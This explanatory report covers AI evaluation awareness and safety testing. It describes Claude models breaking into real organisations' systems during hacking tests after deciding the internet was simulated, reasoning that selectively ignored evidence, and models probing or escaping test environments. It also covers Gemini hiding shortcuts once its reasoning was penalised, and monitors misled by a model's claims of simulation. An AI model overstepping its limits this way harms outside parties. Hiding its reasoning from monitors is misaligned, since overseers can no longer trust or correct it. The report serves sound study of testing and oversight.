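Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic artificially suppressed the model's internal signals of test awareness to see how its behavior changed. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card, the model became more willing to cooperate with human misuse and harmful instructions, but the suppression had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. If the model had only been pretending to be honest for the test, its deception should have increased sharply. This argument depends on how completely the method suppressed test awareness, and the result may not apply to Mythos 5.2, which is several models newer.

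Developers can also build tests that look more like real use. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having a new model write it. This gives the model much less reason to suspect a test, but it cannot cover dangerous situations that have not yet come up in real conversations. Anthropic also instructs Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and the company does not rely on pre-release tests alone.

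A bad test result seems safer to trust than a good one. If awareness of being tested only ever improves a model's behavior, a model that deceives people in a test will deceive them at least as often in use, so a developer has good reason to halt a release over such a result. OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that a model's reasoning about being in a test reduced its covert misbehavior, which is consistent with this assumption.

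But awareness of being tested does not always improve behavior. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes later work by Google DeepMind researchers, who found that Gemini's response to an artificial scenario depended on how it interpreted the scenario's purpose. When it interpreted the scenario as a puzzle or a hacking exercise, it behaved less ethically, apparently because it treated the unethical act as the solution. A test can therefore also overstate the danger, and a reviewer who does not know how the model interpreted the scenario cannot tell which way to correct the result.

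### Models that attacked real systems during tests

A model that behaves worse in simulations is dangerous if it cannot reliably tell whether it is in one. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. Anthropic found three by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It found the fourth, which dated from January, in August among transcripts that the review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

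All four happened in hacking tests that the security company Irregular had built. In these tests, a model must retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking, as OpenAI had in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

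In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined the models' reasoning and found that they had not all made the same mistake.

| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real | Published malicious software in a public repository |
| Internal research model | It was on a complete copy of the internet | Attacked outsiders, then stopped when it realized its error |
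| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company that formed part of the exercise | Attacked the company in four separate runs |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic has not yet analyzed this in depth | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

Anthropic at first blamed what it called a "failure of operational security", according to TechSpot. The models had kept describing their surroundings as a simulation, so the company believed they were honestly mistaken. By September it thought this interpretation was too generous, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

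Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs only about 1% of the time. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

Anthropic then replayed the transcript from just before the model committed to its plan, and added stronger evidence that the internet was real. In 88% of replays, the model now wrote that its target might be real, up from about 11%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the new evidence. Only telling the model outright that the machine was live on the public internet reliably stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of replays.

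In replays that began partway through an attack, a reminder to stay within the task's limits worked 90% of the time if it was the last thing Mythos 5 read, and 40% of the time if the model had taken three more steps since. Because the attack was already under way, the replays may exaggerate how resistant the model would be to a reminder at the start. They are still strong evidence against the idea that better information alone would have made Mythos 5 behave well.

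Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

### The open connection and the trusting prompt

Leaving the connection open was a failure of fidelity, because the plan called for an isolated environment and the people responsible did not provide one. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if they had. The failure is embarrassing because somebody could have caught it simply by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine before starting.

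The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, which was its standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute followed its plan, but the plan relied on the model to stay within the exercise. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default.

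Irregular's exercises also had a design weakness. The prompt stated that the model was cut off from the internet, which became false exactly when the model's own caution was the only protection left. A model's good behavior is a weak backup for isolation if it depends on the isolation working. Suppose isolation fails in one run in 1,000, and a model that knows it is on the real internet attacks outsiders in 1% of runs. If the two protections were independent, an attack would happen once in 100,000 runs. But if the model believes the prompt, and attacks in half of the runs it takes for simulations, an attack would happen once in 2,000 runs.

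The prompts also never specified which systems were off limits. This mattered most for Opus 4.7, which correctly identified its target as real and treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Better instructions could have helped with Opus 4.7, but would probably have done less for Mythos 5.

If the isolation had worked, nobody outside would have been harmed, but Anthropic might not have learned how reckless Mythos 5 could be. Anthropic's alignment tests had given no indication of misconduct this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The audit is an example of means-ends decoupling because Anthropic carried it out and it still missed the fault, whereas the open connection was a failure to do what the plan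 required.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practiced on deliberately impossible tasks, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure, and the other skipped these exercises. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. As with GPT-4o, whose testers had been uneasy, the reviewers had weak evidence of a fault but strong evidence that people liked the model.

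In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. It also arranged for METR to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and employees, who may share confidential information.

### Rebuilding the incidents as tests

Anthropic has since added versions of the incidents to its pre-release tests. One copies the hacking exercise, and another gives models coding tasks they cannot finish without probing or breaking out of their test environment.

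| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempted to leave the environment in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer models did much better, but their remaining misconduct raises the original difficulty again. In every harmful run of the hacking exercise, the model had written that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake. This time it was right, because the other parts were played by an AI system whose messages sometimes read like AI writing. Anthropic cannot tell how much of this misconduct would occur in a real setting, where a model might be more careful or might convince itself that the setting was fake, as Mythos 5 did.

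Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 decided less often that they were in a simulation, and when they did, they were less likely to do something severe. The second improvement is more reassuring because it would still protect people if a model mistook a real situation for a simulation.

Anthropic also checked one of its new tests against a model with a known fault. For research, it had trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat on its tasks. In a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, this variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight normal models did. The test can therefore detect at least this fault, but the result is weaker evidence that it can detect faults nobody has thought to create.

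### Why fewer admissions need not mean less cheating

Developers also monitor a model's written reasoning, where it often describes what it is about to do. This works only while the model keeps doing so. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

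The number of admissions is a product:

admitted shortcuts = shortcuts taken × share admitted.

Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks and reports 90 of them. If reports of shortcuts are penalized, the model can raise its score by taking fewer shortcuts or by reporting fewer. If it still takes 100 but reports only 45, a manager who counts the reports will think the problem has halved, when 45 more shortcuts are now going unreported. Google gives its accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

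The same could happen to measurements of evaluation awareness. If a developer penalized a model for writing that it was in a test, the model would probably write this less often but might still recognize tests just as well. Heidari and colleagues found a weak correlation between the internal signal and the written one, which suggests that one can easily change without the other.

A monitor can avoid being misled by a model's reasoning if it judges what the model does separately from what it writes. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But discarding the reasoning altogether would be a mistake.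 The same monitor caught the internal research model's attack, probably only because that model had noticed the harm it was doing and written about it.
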